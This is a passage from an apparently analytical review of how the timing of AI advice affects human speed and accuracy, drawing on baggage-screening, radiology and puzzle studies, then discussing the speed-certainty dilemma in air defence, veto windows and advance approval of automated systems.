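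Explanations can also mislead people who aren't under time pressure, as they did in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). They increased reliance mostly when the AI was wrong, and overall accuracy barely changed. People also took much longer when the explanation was extremely persuasive, so even a helpful explanation of that kind might use up the time an aid is supposed to save.

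Information about the machine can still help, even when people have little time to read it. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people had 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an automated aid's choice of unmanned vehicle for a mission. They were less accurate in deciding when to use its advice when they had less time, but did better when the aid was more transparent.

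## How the timing of advice changes speed and accuracy

An airport can change how screeners use its software by choosing when they see its answer. With advice-first, a screener can save time by cutting her own search short, but the answer may anchor her, pulling her judgement towards it. With advice-after, she takes her first look without being influenced by the answer, but the software can't help her until she has finished looking.

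### What the order costs an ideal user

The drift diffusion model gives a baseline for the effect of seeing advice first. In the earlier example, a screener working alone is right 95% of the time and takes 1.36 seconds, while her software is right 90% of the time and makes errors independent of hers. If she sees the software's advice before she starts and weighs it ideally, the model predicts that she will still be right 95% of the time but take only 0.48 seconds.

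With advice-after, she looks until the odds are 20 to 1 in favour of her answer, which takes the full 1.36 seconds. If the software then agrees, the odds rise to 180 to 1. In about 14% of cases it disagrees, and the odds drop to about 2.2 to 1. Her answer is still more likely to be right, but she has to look again to regain the certainty she wants.

| Arrangement | Average time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
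| No advice | 1.36 s | 95% |
| Advice-first | 0.48 s | 95% |
| Advice-after, with a second look at disagreements | 1.52 s | 99% |
| Advice-first, with a higher threshold | 1.31 s | 99% |

If an ideal user wants 99% accuracy, the timing of the advice changes her decision time by only a fifth of a second, because evidence is worth the same whenever it arrives. But with advice-after, she can't use the software to decide in half a second. She therefore has no reason to prefer advice-after. The case for it depends on real people giving early advice too much weight, or looking less carefully once they have seen it.

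### Anchoring without a deadline

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) measured anchoring in 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI gave its confidence that each finding was present and put a red triangle beside those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output with the X-ray, and the other eight saw it only after recording their own findings.

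Findings just above and just below the 60% cut-off should be nearly equally likely to be real, so a big difference in how often radiologists report them suggests that the triangle influenced the radiologists. The advice-first group reported 20% of the findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above, a rise of 28 points. The advice-after group reported 25% and 40%, a rise of 15 points. The advice-after group hardly ever changed an answer, so most of its rise must reflect real differences between the findings. Subtracting those 15 points from the advice-first group's rise leaves 13 points, which is a reasonable estimate of the triangle's effect.

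Anchoring raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the findings radiologists agree on most easily, the advice-first group was right 96% of the time when the advice was correct and 62% when it was wrong, compared with 94% and 66% for the advice-after group. Over all findings, the advice-first group was 91% accurate, the advice-after group 90%, and the AI alone 94%.

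Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice took about as long per image as those who saw the advice first, averaging 191 seconds against 189. But individual averages ranged from just over a minute to more than six, so a study of 19 people could easily have missed a real difference. The radiologists who answered before seeing the advice also rarely used it as a second opinion, changing only about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's.

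In an experiment by Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, reported in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians were most accurate and best calibrated when the AI gave its advice after their initial diagnosis, and did worst with no advice. When the advice came after their diagnosis, they also studied the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. But the experimenters had them think aloud as they worked, which is quite unlike deciding in a few seconds.

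### Baggage screening with 4.5 or 9 seconds

Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had people inspect X-ray images of luggage under time pressure, for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid and some had an aid of low reliability. In one experiment the aid gave its advice before people inspected the image, and in the other it gave its advice afterwards, before they made their final decision.

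When the advice came before people made their own assessment, the shorter time limit lowered performance whether or not they had an aid. When it came afterwards, the shorter limit lowered performance only for people working alone. Rieger and Manzey conclude that an aid can reduce the harm from time pressure, but only if its advice follows the person's own assessment.

A likely reason is that late advice can make up for what a short look missed. A screener who has searched half the bag and then hears that it contains a weapon can correct her answer. If she hears first that the bag is harmless, she may use her 4.5 seconds less well. But each order had its own experiment, so comparing them is less reliable than if one experiment had tested both.

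Neither order made hurried people better than unhurried ones, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

### Logic puzzles with a timer

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, reached a conclusion more favourable to giving advice first. Their participants played doctors treating sick aliens. They were given each alien's symptoms and a set of rules, and had to find the medicine that used the most symptoms. The best medicine scored one point, and a correct but inferior one scored half a point.

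The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 0.70. It also gave a reason, which people could check against the rules. Over-reliance was measured as the share of the AI's inferior or wrong recommendations that people adopted.

In the experiment with 316 people, each person worked for 20 minutes, either with or without timers on the screen. One timer counted down 60 seconds for each puzzle, but people could keep working after it reached zero. With advice-after, this timer added 20 seconds for reconsidering.

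| Condition | Score per puzzle | Time per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, no AI | 0.66 | 86 s | – |
| No timer, advice-first | 0.77 | 76 s | 41% |
| No timer, advice-after | 0.79 | 79 s | 36% |
| Timer, no AI | 0.51 | 44 s | – |
| Timer, advice-first | 0.74 | 41 s | 59% |
| Timer, advice-after | 0.76 | 55 s | 44% |

Without timers, the order of advice made no reliable difference. With timers, people took 14 seconds less per puzzle with advice-first than with advice-after. Their scores were similar, but they over-relied on the AI more. At these averages, a person would score roughly 22 points in 20 minutes with advice-first, 17 with advice-after and 14 with no AI.

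People lost few points from the extra over-reliance because it could occur only on the 40% of puzzles where the AI's recommendation was inferior or wrong. The rise from 41% to 59% under time pressure therefore affected about seven puzzles in 100, and the AI's medicine still earned half a point on some of those. The same rise would have been much more serious if a wrong medicine could have killed the patient.

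Hurried people who got the AI's advice first also scored higher in 41 seconds than people working alone did in 86. People working alone didn't match that combination of speed and accuracy at either pace. But copying the AI's answer every time would have scored 0.70 points per puzzle within a few seconds, so the hurried people with advice spent most of their 41 seconds gaining another 0.04.

### Habits that outlast the pressure

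An earlier experiment with 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without timers. Advice-first was 17 seconds faster per puzzle than advice-after in both kinds of shift. But the timers affected people's behaviour less than Swaroop and colleagues expected, apparently because people kept the habits they had formed under time pressure.

People who started without a timer sped up when it appeared and stayed fast after it was removed. Some of that speed may have come from practice, since they had already worked two shifts by the time they returned to an untimed one. There was also a sign that time pressure changed how people used the AI. How much they over-relied on it in their first shift predicted how much they did so later only when that first shift was timed.

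If this also happens at work, a screener who learns to accept the software's answer during the morning rush may keep accepting it in the quiet afternoon. A manager who watched her only in the afternoon could mistake this habit for her considered opinion of the software.

### Why the two papers favour different orders

Much of the disagreement comes from the deadlines. Rieger and Manzey fixed how long people could inspect an image, so people gained little by deciding early. Swaroop and colleagues let people move on to the next puzzle as soon as they answered, so every second saved was useful. An experiment with a fixed viewing time can't show the main advantage of giving advice first, which is saving time.

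The tasks also differ. A screener who stops searching can miss a knife she never looked at, and a message that the bag is harmless doesn't help her check the rest of it. In the puzzles, all the rules and symptoms were on the screen, and the AI's reason showed people which ones to check, so early advice could shorten the work without replacing it.

Finally, the papers use different measures of success. Rieger and Manzey tested whether an aid protected performance from time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues weighed accuracy and time together and preferred advice-first because it saved time at a similar accuracy. Accuracy in their study was, if anything, slightly higher with advice-after, so someone who cared only about avoiding errors could read these results as mild support for that order.

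Advice-after therefore suits a task in which people will spend a fixed time looking anyway and a miss does serious harm. Advice-first suits a long queue of cases in which the person can check the advice quickly and mistakes do little harm. An airport checkpoint has a long queue, and a miss there can do very serious harm, so neither paper shows which timing is better there.

### A fast aid and a slower, better one

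An AI sometimes takes longer to give a more reliable answer, so a designer has to choose between speed and reliability. The drone experiment by Baker and colleagues compared a fast aid with a slow one. People had 2.5 seconds to say whether an object was a target, and any later answer counted as a miss. The fast aid coloured its marker at once and was right 78% of the time, while the slow aid took between 0.9 and 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

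| | Fast aid | Slow aid |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the aid | 78% | 90% |
| People's accuracy with correct advice | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| People's accuracy with wrong advice | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| People's overall accuracy, calculated from the rows above | 79% | 87% |

Baker and colleagues write that the timing of advice "dictates the mechanism of team failure". They say the instant cue made people comply blindly, while the delay gave them time to form their own view, so wrong advice made them hesitate. This is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it, because speed and reliability varied together. To separate their effects, the researchers would have needed a fast aid that was right 90% of the time or a slow one that was right 78% of the time.

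The difference in reliability doesn't obviously explain the result, though. An ideal user would follow the more reliable aid more closely and so do worse when it was wrong, but these people did better. Perhaps they sometimes answered before the slow aid's cue arrived. The study also had no condition without an aid to show how well people did alone. The paper describes its blocks as alternating between the two aids in one place and between low and high workload in another.

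The team results need similar caution because the teams were simulated, and their members had not discussed a decision or seen a colleague hesitate. Simulated teams of eight reached 100% accuracy when the slow aid was wrong, compared with 74% when the fast aid was wrong. The paper also reports that adding a computer's estimate of each person's judgement, based on recordings of their brain activity, raised the 74% to 82%.

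### Dividing the time

With advice-after, a deadline can shorten either the person's first look or the time they have to reconsider. Cao and colleagues limited these separately and found that people followed the AI more when they had longer to consider its suggestion. Swaroop and colleagues summarise that study as showing that cutting the time to reconsider usually reduced reliance, while cutting the first look had no consistent effect.

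If an airport allows eight seconds per bag, it might give a screener seven seconds to look and one to respond to the software's advice. Her first answer would be stronger, but she would probably stick to it even when the software correctly disagreed. With four seconds for each, her first answer would be weaker, but she would have more chance to correct it. The better the software is compared with her, the more sense it makes to leave time for reconsidering.

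More time also helps people reject wrong advice they have already seen. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, had 47 people predict whether students would pass a course, with an AI's prediction on the screen from the start. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate, but reversed some of its correct predictions. People rejected 48% of these reversed predictions when they had ten seconds and 67% when they had 25. They rejected only about 10% of the other predictions, however long they had.

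This suggests giving more time to the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. Rastogi and colleagues worked out when this policy would be ideal. They assumed that extra time makes people more accurate when the AI's confidence is low, because they can correct its mistakes, and less accurate when its confidence is high, because they may end up rejecting good advice. If both are true, each high-confidence case should get the shortest time allowed and the low-confidence cases should share the rest. With equal numbers of high- and low-confidence cases and an average of 17.5 seconds per case, that could mean ten seconds for each high-confidence case and 25 for each low-confidence one.

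They tried this on 479 people, with an AI that lacked some of the information people had:

| Condition | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the AI was wrong and its confidence low |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 s for every case | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every case | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 s or 25 s at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, time set by its confidence | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| AI, time set by its confidence and people told why | 61.9% | 43.8% |

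Changing the time alone made almost no difference. When people were also told that the AI's confidence was low, they did better on the cases it got wrong, but overall accuracy was still no higher than with equal times. Nobody saw the AI's confidence without also getting the adjusted times, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time mattered.

Even in the best arrangement, people were 18 percentage points less accurate on those AI mistakes than people who had never seen the AI's advice, although both groups had 25 seconds. Extra time can weaken anchoring, but here a large effect remained.

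The policy may also have made people distrust good advice. People who got extra time without an explanation agreed with high-confidence predictions 84% of the time, compared with about 88% in the groups with equal or random times. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that people underestimated the AI because they had extra time only for the doubtful cases.

### Help that adapts to the person and the moment

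A machine could also choose the order of advice for each person and case. Swaroop and colleagues explored this with data from people who had received a random mixture of advice-first, advice-after and no advice. They split these people in half by how much they over-relied on the advice. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the half that over-relied more scored about 55% with advice-first and 70% with advice-after, but took longer with advice-after. The other half were generally as accurate with advice-first as with advice-after, and faster.

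A machine might be able to tell the two groups apart, because people's reliance in the first ten minutes predicted their reliance in the next ten. Personality questionnaires were much less useful. But the researchers found these patterns by searching existing results, and they didn't test a system that switched between orders.

Switching the timing of advice between puzzles may itself change how people use it. Without timers, people who saw the advice first on only some puzzles over-relied on it more than people who always saw it first. Swaroop and colleagues found no such effect under time pressure, perhaps because people were already relying heavily on the AI.

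Early help can also be a prompt to look carefully. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 chess players play full games in which an AI sometimes revealed the best move at a critical moment and sometimes said only that the moment was critical. Revealing the move helped more at that point, but players made more mistakes and took longer on the next moves. The alert alone improved their play both at that point and afterwards. For expert players, the alert gave over 70% of the benefit of being told the move.

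Checkpoint software could similarly prompt a screener to look again without showing what it had found. A second look takes time, however, and Poulidis and colleagues recommend direct instructions when speed matters most, as when pilots must avoid a mid-air collision.

Even a direct instruction takes time to hear. In *Timing the Message*, Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues (2025) trained an AI to warn simulated drivers and pilots. They assumed that each spoken word takes about 0.3 seconds and that the person then needs about 0.6 seconds to react. The AI trained with these delays kept the simulated person safe and on task in 97% of piloting runs and 93% of driving runs. When it was trained without them, success fell to 22% and 28%, because the warnings came too late.

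The messages worked best when the action came first, as in "Slow down", with the reason added only if there was time. But if the listener reacted too slowly, no wording could make up for the delay. In the piloting task, success fell from 97% to 11% when the reaction took about 0.9 seconds instead of 0.6, even with an AI trained for the longer delay. The result shows that advice can lose its value abruptly as a deadline approaches, though real people may cope better than these simulated ones, who had no other way to notice the danger zones.

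### When late advice is worse than none

Correct advice can still do harm if it arrives late. A person may stop examining the problem early to leave time for the advice, or miss the deadline while reading it. More generally, research reported by ESMT Berlin, a business school, concluded that a machine's predictions can increase some kinds of error, as well as the time and effort a decision takes.

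To compare late advice with none, let p be the accuracy of the person's first answer, after any time they have given up to make room for the advice. As before, q is the machine's reliability, and H and F are the chances that the person accepts conflicting advice when it is right and when it is wrong. If a share m of decisions miss the deadline because of the advice, and right and wrong decisions are equally likely to do so, then

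accuracy in time = (1 − m)·[p + (1 − p)qH − p(1 − q)F]

Late advice is worse than none when people who receive it decide less accurately than they would have by spending all the available time on their own assessment.

Suppose a screener is right 85% of the time alone and the software is right 90% of the time. At the average rates Berger and colleagues found, with H at 34% and F at 20%, advice raises her accuracy to about 88% if it takes her no extra time. That gain disappears if the advice makes her miss the deadline on more than about one bag in 30, or if it leaves her so little time to look for herself that her first answers are right less than 81% of the time.

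If she can't read the advice, reconsider and act before the deadline, H and F are effectively zero. The advice then can't improve her answer, and any time she spends waiting for it is wasted. The software should therefore withhold its advice once she has too little time left to use it.

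## The speed-certainty dilemma

A screener who runs out of time to use the software's advice can usually send the bag to be searched. If the bag is harmless, its owner has lost a few minutes. An air-defence crew watching an unidentified object approach may have no such option. If the crew fires early, it may shoot down an airliner, and if it waits until it is sure, the object may already have hit.

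Flemisch and colleagues derive the speed-certainty dilemma from the speed-accuracy tradeoff. Unlike the tradeoff, which affects everyone who hurries, the dilemma arises only when someone has to reach a given level of certainty before acting and doesn't have time to reach it.

### The 2024 model

The model starts with two copies of Boyd's decision loop, one for the person and one for the co-system, and couples them so that what happens in one can affect the other. For example, a co-system might classify a radar track while the crew is still looking at it, and the crew's decision to hold fire might stop the co-system from launching.

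Flemisch and colleagues extend the two loops into a model of cooperative control. In *Human Factors and Human Systems Integration of Military Applications of Generative AI*, Flemisch (2025, slides) describes how this model combines shared control, where person and machine steer together, with traded control, where they hand the task back and forth.

The paper's most urgent example is the Kinzhal, a very fast Russian missile that pressures other countries to build defences that operate at machine speed. Another example is the loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target. The researchers say it matters a great deal in this case whether the operator or the co-system makes the final decision. Because the weapon can circle, its operator has some time, and the deadline depends more on when the target will move away. The researchers also apply the model to manufacturing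 with AI support, where a worker can often stop the machine and think.

Flemisch and colleagues offer the model as a way to organise research and prepare experiments. They write that it is not yet a solution, although the paper's full title includes the words "to solve the speed-certainty-dilemma".

The 2025 slides use the dilemma model again and list "fast – slow" among the tensions between people and AI. *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), a report from NATO's research organisation, STO, distinguishes real-time control from control exercised beforehand. If control beforehand is good enough, the crew may not need to become certain during the attack.

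### Four premises

The numbered argument below is a reconstruction, not the researchers' own wording.

1. Sometimes the time available is shorter than a person needs to become certain enough to act.
2. A machine can answer in the time available.
3. A person can't check that answer much faster than they could make the decision themselves.
4. Some actions are wrong unless a person is certain enough that they are justified.

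In such cases, people must either act before they are certain enough or become certain too late. A person working alone already faces this choice if time is short and the action requires certainty. The two premises about the machine explain why adding it doesn't automatically help.

### Detecting the threat earlier

A crew that sees a missile sooner has longer to decide. Suppose a missile covers two kilometres a second, the ship's radar picks it up 40 kilometres away, and the crew must fire at least eight seconds before impact. The crew then has 12 seconds to decide. If it needs 30 seconds to become certain enough, it must either fire before it is certain enough or miss the deadline. A sensor further forward that detects the missile at 100 kilometres gives the crew 42 seconds, enough to avoid that choice.

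But the crew may see an object without being able to identify it. A distant airliner and a distant missile may look the same until the track turns towards the ship, and if they do, the crew spends most of its extra half-minute waiting. And if opponents respond by doubling the missile's speed, the better sensor gives the crew only 17 seconds.

In computer security, the time available can shrink quickly. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, a 2026 opinion article, cites an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first known use in an attack. The average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projected an average of less than a minute by 2028.

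Defenders can avoid some of this pressure by finding flaws before anyone discloses them. The same article mentions that Anthropic's Claude found more than 500 serious flaws in widely used open-source software. A software company can start looking at any time, while a ship's crew has to wait for something to appear on the radar.

### Fast answers in unfamiliar conditions

*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports a US Air Force experiment in which people and software drew up plans for a simulated battle. The software took less than a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. The best software produced workable plans 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people.

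The comparison favours the machines somewhat, because it compares the best of them with typical human performance. The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so the organisers added airfield closures and delays by hand. And producing a workable plan of attack is different from correctly judging that a radar track is hostile. Still, the experiment leaves little doubt that software can produce useful answers long before people do.

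Those answers may be much less reliable in conditions that are new to the software. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, warned that image recognition worked poorly outside certain conditions. AI has improved a lot since then, but a military opponent will look for conditions in which it still fails. White (2026), of the US Army War College, warns that an enemy could feed false signals into sensors to provoke a predictable reaction, and that models trained on past data can't predict truly new events.

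Suppose a system is right 97% of the time in familiar conditions and 60% in unfamiliar ones. If one case in ten is unfamiliar, it is right 93% of the time overall. If an opponent makes half the cases unfamiliar, its overall accuracy drops to 79%. A crew that needs 90% certainty could rely on the system in the first situation but not in the second, and the crew might not know which situation it was in.

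The machine can still be useful, because people also do badly when something unfamiliar happens and they have ten seconds to deal with it. The fair comparison is with a hurried person under the same conditions. But the dilemma remains if the crew can't tell how far to trust the machine's answer, even when it arrives in time.

### Checking an answer

The Cipher Brief argues that checking an AI's work doesn't help much. A person who repeats the work loses most of the time the AI saved, and a person who only glances at the result can catch obvious mistakes but can't tell whether the reasoning was right.

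Its clearest example, which doesn't involve AI, is Microsoft's use of "digital escorts". Microsoft employed engineers in China to maintain US government computer systems. Because Pentagon rules restricted foreigners' access to those systems, the company hired escorts in the United States to enter the engineers' changes. According to a 2025 investigation by ProPublica, the escorts often didn't understand what they were entering. The changes went through a person before they took effect, but that person wasn't in a position to stop a bad one.

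The amount of output can cause the same problem. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two companies' systems each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds each, a person would need nearly 17 hours to check one system's output. Checking only the top three for each problem would take ten minutes, but the person would then be relying on the software's ranking.

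Some answers, though, are much easier to check than to find. Checking a completed sudoku takes far less time than solving one. If software draws a frame around a pistol, a baggage screener can confirm it at a glance, but if the software finds nothing, she has to search the whole bag to be sure it is right.

A machine's answer is checkable in time if

m + c + a ≤ T

where m is the machine's time, c is the person's checking time, a is the time to act, and T is the time available. Suppose the software takes 0.2 seconds and pressing a key takes 0.4. If confirming a framed pistol takes half a second, the total is 1.1 seconds. If confirming that a bag is harmless takes three seconds, the total is 3.6. With two seconds per bag, the screener can check the software's finds but not its all-clears.

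Designers can therefore weaken the third premise by having the machine show evidence that a person can verify quickly. This is harder for an air-defence crew, because "this aircraft is hostile" is a claim about someone's intentions, and the crew may have only the same ambiguous radar track that the machine used. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that time pressure, limited human attention and opaque systems can leave people with little influence over a decision even when they formally keep the authority to make it.

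In the air-traffic experiments, people were also slower when they correctly overruled wrong advice, which is when checking matters most. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace* points out that if the person then has to take over the task, they must understand both the situation and what the automation was doing about it. This may take longer than handling the situation without automation from the start.

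### Certainty in advance

A car's airbag inflates during a crash without anyone approving it. Engineers test the system beforehand, and regulators and drivers accept that it will act by itself under certain conditions. A person may need to be certain before some actions, but perhaps they can become certain days or months before they need to act.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) argues that people should deliberate before an operation involving autonomous weapons, because they can train themselves to make some quick ethical judgements but can't speed up careful deliberation. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2025) likewise argues that people can keep control and responsibility when they use such systems to extend their own will.

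Someone could agree that certainty is necessary but deny that anyone has to reach it during the event. This is the best objection to the whole argument because it disputes only the timing. Its weakness is that being certain about a kind of case doesn't automatically make someone certain about each example.

Suppose a system flags 99% of missiles and wrongly flags 1% of airliners. In a test with equal numbers of both, 99% of its alarms are correct. On a day when one track in 1,000 is a missile, about 9% of its alarms are correct. A commander who approved automatic firing because of that test would be badly wrong to leave it on in peacetime, even though the system's hit and false alarm rates hadn't changed. Approval therefore has to specify when and where it applies, and a person or a system has to detect when those conditions end.

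Ruling out rare errors also takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that a system makes fewer than one error in 1,000 cases, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without an error. The trials must resemble real attacks, including attacks by opponents who have studied the system.

### When one more second is worth it

A crew with some time left has to decide whether to use it. Suppose the harm from a hit on the ship is M = 100 and the harm from shooting down an airliner is F = 900. By the formula F/(F + M), the crew should fire only if it is more than 90% certain that the object is hostile.

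Waiting one second brings another sensor reading, which is right 90% of the time and independent of the earlier evidence. But there is a chance h that the extra second will make it too late to fire. If L₀ is the expected loss from choosing now, L₁ the expected loss from choosing after the reading, and L₂ the expected loss from being too late, waiting is worthwhile when

h < (L₀ − L₁)/(L₂ − L₁)

| Certainty that the object is hostile | Best choice now | Loss now | Loss after the reading, if still in time | Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of being too late is |
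|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Hold fire | 80 | 26 | Anything below 100% |
| 95% | Fire | 45 | 14 | Below 38% |
| 99% | Fire | 9 | 9 | Never, for one reading |

At 95% certainty, firing at once has a 5% chance of destroying an airliner, for an expected loss of 0.05 × 900 = 45. If the crew instead takes another reading and fires only if it indicates a missile, it destroys an airliner in 0.5% of cases and lets a missile through in 9.5%, for an expected loss of 4.5 + 9.5 = 14. If waiting for the reading makes the shot too late, the expected loss is 95. The crew should accept quite a high risk of being late because a wrong shot does so much harm.

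If the crew is already 99% certain that the object is hostile, one more reading that indicates an airliner would only lower that to 92%. The crew would still fire, so a single reading has no value by itself. Two readings could change the decision, and waiting for both would cut the expected loss from 9 to 2.7. The wait is worthwhile if the total risk of being too late is below about 6.5%. A crew that looks only one second ahead can therefore stop collecting readings too soon.

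The 80% row shows the dilemma. The crew isn't certain enough to fire, so it loses nothing by waiting. If time runs out then, it should still hold fire, even though the object is probably a missile. Under the formula, holding fire has the lower expected loss, but that loss is still 80, and one more second would have cut it to 26.

Estimating these numbers is the hard part in practice. A crew that doesn't know how fast the object is moving can't know h, and officers' estimates of the relative harms may differ by a factor of ten.

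### Reversible first steps

A crew that can't yet justify firing may be able to do something less drastic. It could warn the aircraft by radio, turn the ship away or try to jam the missile's guidance. If a measure costs F when it is needless and prevents a share e of the harm when it is needed, it is worthwhile once the probability of an attack exceeds

F/(F + eM)

If jamming an airliner causes a loss of 10, and jamming an attacker works half the time, that threshold is 10/(10 + 50), or 17%. At 80% certainty, jamming reduces the crew's expected loss from 80 to 42. A radio warning may be even better, because an airliner's reply would also give the crew new evidence.

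The Cipher Brief proposes treating reversible and irreversible actions differently. Software can patch a flaw in an isolated computer right away because someone can undo the patch later, but nobody can undo a lethal strike. White wants automatic systems to default to defensive or standby measures when they are uncertain.

Starting with a low-risk, reversible step works only if such a step is available and its effects can be undone. A patch might shut down a hospital's records system for an hour, and removing the patch would not undo the harm. An opponent might also mistake a defensive manoeuvre for preparation to attack. Where a good first step exists, though, it directly addresses the dilemma, because it requires much less certainty and may leave time to gather more evidence.

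### Approval before the event

Devitt calls her proposal an "advance control directive". It resembles an advance care directive, in which a patient says what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Commanders would work with a system during its development and in simulations and exercises before writing down what it may do in a future operation. For a very fast system, the simulation would run slowly enough for people to work through each decision and its probabilities.

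The medical comparison is limited because a patient accepts risks to their own body, while a commander's directive also exposes other people to risk, and they haven't consented. Devitt describes her chapter as a proposal for a method and leaves the specific legal and ethical limits for each weapon to be worked out.

White proposes that commanders set how confident a system must be before it acts. They would require near-certainty in an ambiguous crisis, where a mistake could start a war, and accept less during a fast attack on their own forces. This is essentially an application of the cost formula, since the relative costs differ between the two situations. But even a strict threshold gives little protection if the system's confidence is poorly calibrated.

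In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) ask whether people facing hypersonic weapons should control only the planning of automated actions or also keep the power to start and stop them. They say there is no clear answer yet. A commander could combine the two by approving automatic interception of objects flying faster than any airliner can and leaving slower ones to the crew.

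### What silence means in a veto window

van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, designed controls for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. For routine manoeuvres, the boats act first and tell the operator afterwards, who can override them where that is still physically possible. For safety-critical actions, the operator sees a countdown, and the system acts when the operator approves or the countdown ends.

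The researchers call the second mode "human-approved execution", which is misleading if the system also acts when nobody responds. An operator who is distracted, or dealing with another boat, hasn't approved anything. Designers can lock critical tasks so nobody can switch them to the autonomous mode during a mission, but this isn't enough if the countdown remains.

Suppose an operator needs eight seconds to check a proposal and has ten seconds to veto it. That is enough time for one proposal, but if two boats send proposals at once, the operator finishes checking the second after 16 seconds, six seconds too late. The second boat then acts without a check if silence counts as approval, or may miss its chance to act if silence counts as refusal. The operator is again forced to trade speed against certainty, and the designer has already made that choice by setting the default.

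A visible countdown at least shows the operator how much time is left. Two naval experts tried a more automated interface and a less automated one in a scenario that became steadily more urgent, and neither was clearly better in every situation. Two other experts then evaluated a version that mixed the two. Four experts are enough to find problems with a design, but too few to show how often operators would stop a wrong action in time.

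### Prepared routines

People can also respond faster by planning their response beforehand. Neerincx and colleagues recommend "plays", a term borrowed from sport for coordinated actions that a team plans in advance. If a ship's crew has already agreed who will warn an aircraft, who will turn the ship and when the machine may start jamming, the crew only has to recognise the situation and start the routine.

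Prepared routines are one of six guidelines that Neerincx and colleagues give for planning teams of people and machines:

- Anticipate what is likely to happen and when the workload will peak.
- Move tasks between people and machines as urgency and workload change.
- Prepare routines, and rehearse them in realistic scenarios.
- Adapt how much information people get and how the team carries out its tasks.
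- Help people to trust the machine as much as it deserves.
- Monitor the team's performance, cooperation and condition throughout.

Anticipation can give people more time, while routines and less information can reduce the time they need. Following the advice on trust may increase the time they need, because Neerincx and colleagues suggest that software should prompt people to question its answers. They therefore also want to keep the extra effort low. A crew could do most of this questioning during training and after an event, when no decision is urgent.

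The guidelines come from a literature review and two workshops with experts, not from an experiment that compared teams with and without them. They are sensible, but this work does not show how many seconds they save.

A routine also depends on the crew recognising the situation correctly. Neerincx and colleagues note that stress can make people stick more firmly to their first choice. A crew that starts the missile routine in response to a damaged airliner may interpret later evidence to fit that choice. Rehearsals should therefore include cases in which the crew has to abandon a routine halfway through.

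### Whether the faster side wins

The argument for machine speed is partly arithmetic. Suppose a team takes 60 seconds to observe and understand a situation, 20 to decide and five to act. A machine that cuts the observing and understanding to one second reduces the total from 85 seconds to 26. An even faster machine could save at most one more second, because the person still takes 20 seconds to decide. The Cipher Brief concludes that an opponent who lets machines decide will operate at a completely different pace. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, similarly expects uncrewed aircraft that manoeuvre faster than an enemy can detect or counter.

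The Cipher Brief limits its argument for letting machines make military decisions to situations where the difference in speed is becoming decisive. It starts with computer security because mistakes there put fewer lives directly at risk. It also argues that a reviewer who approves everything without being able to check it makes the system slower and no safer. It proposes either slowing or narrowing the system until the reviewer can check its decisions, or admitting that the machine is deciding and designing the safeguards accordingly.

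Sceptics doubt that faster decisions bring the advantage supporters expect. Daniels argues that a good decision at the right moment can be worth more than a quick one, and that a side can move so fast that its actions no longer relate to what the opponent is doing. He cites a 2020 RAND wargame in which machine speed led to quicker escalation and machines responded less well than people might to signals that the other side wanted to de-escalate. The wargame shows how speed could make both sides worse off, though a single game can't show how likely that is.

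According to HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, Boyd thought that real advantage lay in disrupting how an opponent makes sense of events, and not in speed alone. His decision loop has nonetheless become a slogan for speed. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, makes a case similar to HCSS's and adds that when the parts of a system react to each other very quickly, people have less time to recover from a failure. White gives the example of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms helped wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. He fears two countries' automated weapons could react to each other in the same way after a single false alarm.

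Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different kinds of contest in mind. Against a missile in flight, the deadline is physical, and a defence that misses it fails however good the decision was. But beating the deadline by a wider margin has no value in itself. If a machine identifies the missile in one second instead of eight, the crew can fire seven seconds sooner or use those seven seconds to check the identification and be more certain of it.

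A crisis between two governments may have no such deadline until one side creates it. If a radar fault makes one country fire a warning shot, the other gains little by replying within a second, and a ten-minute delay could give someone time to phone the other side.

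## Cases in which a machine can act before a person can check

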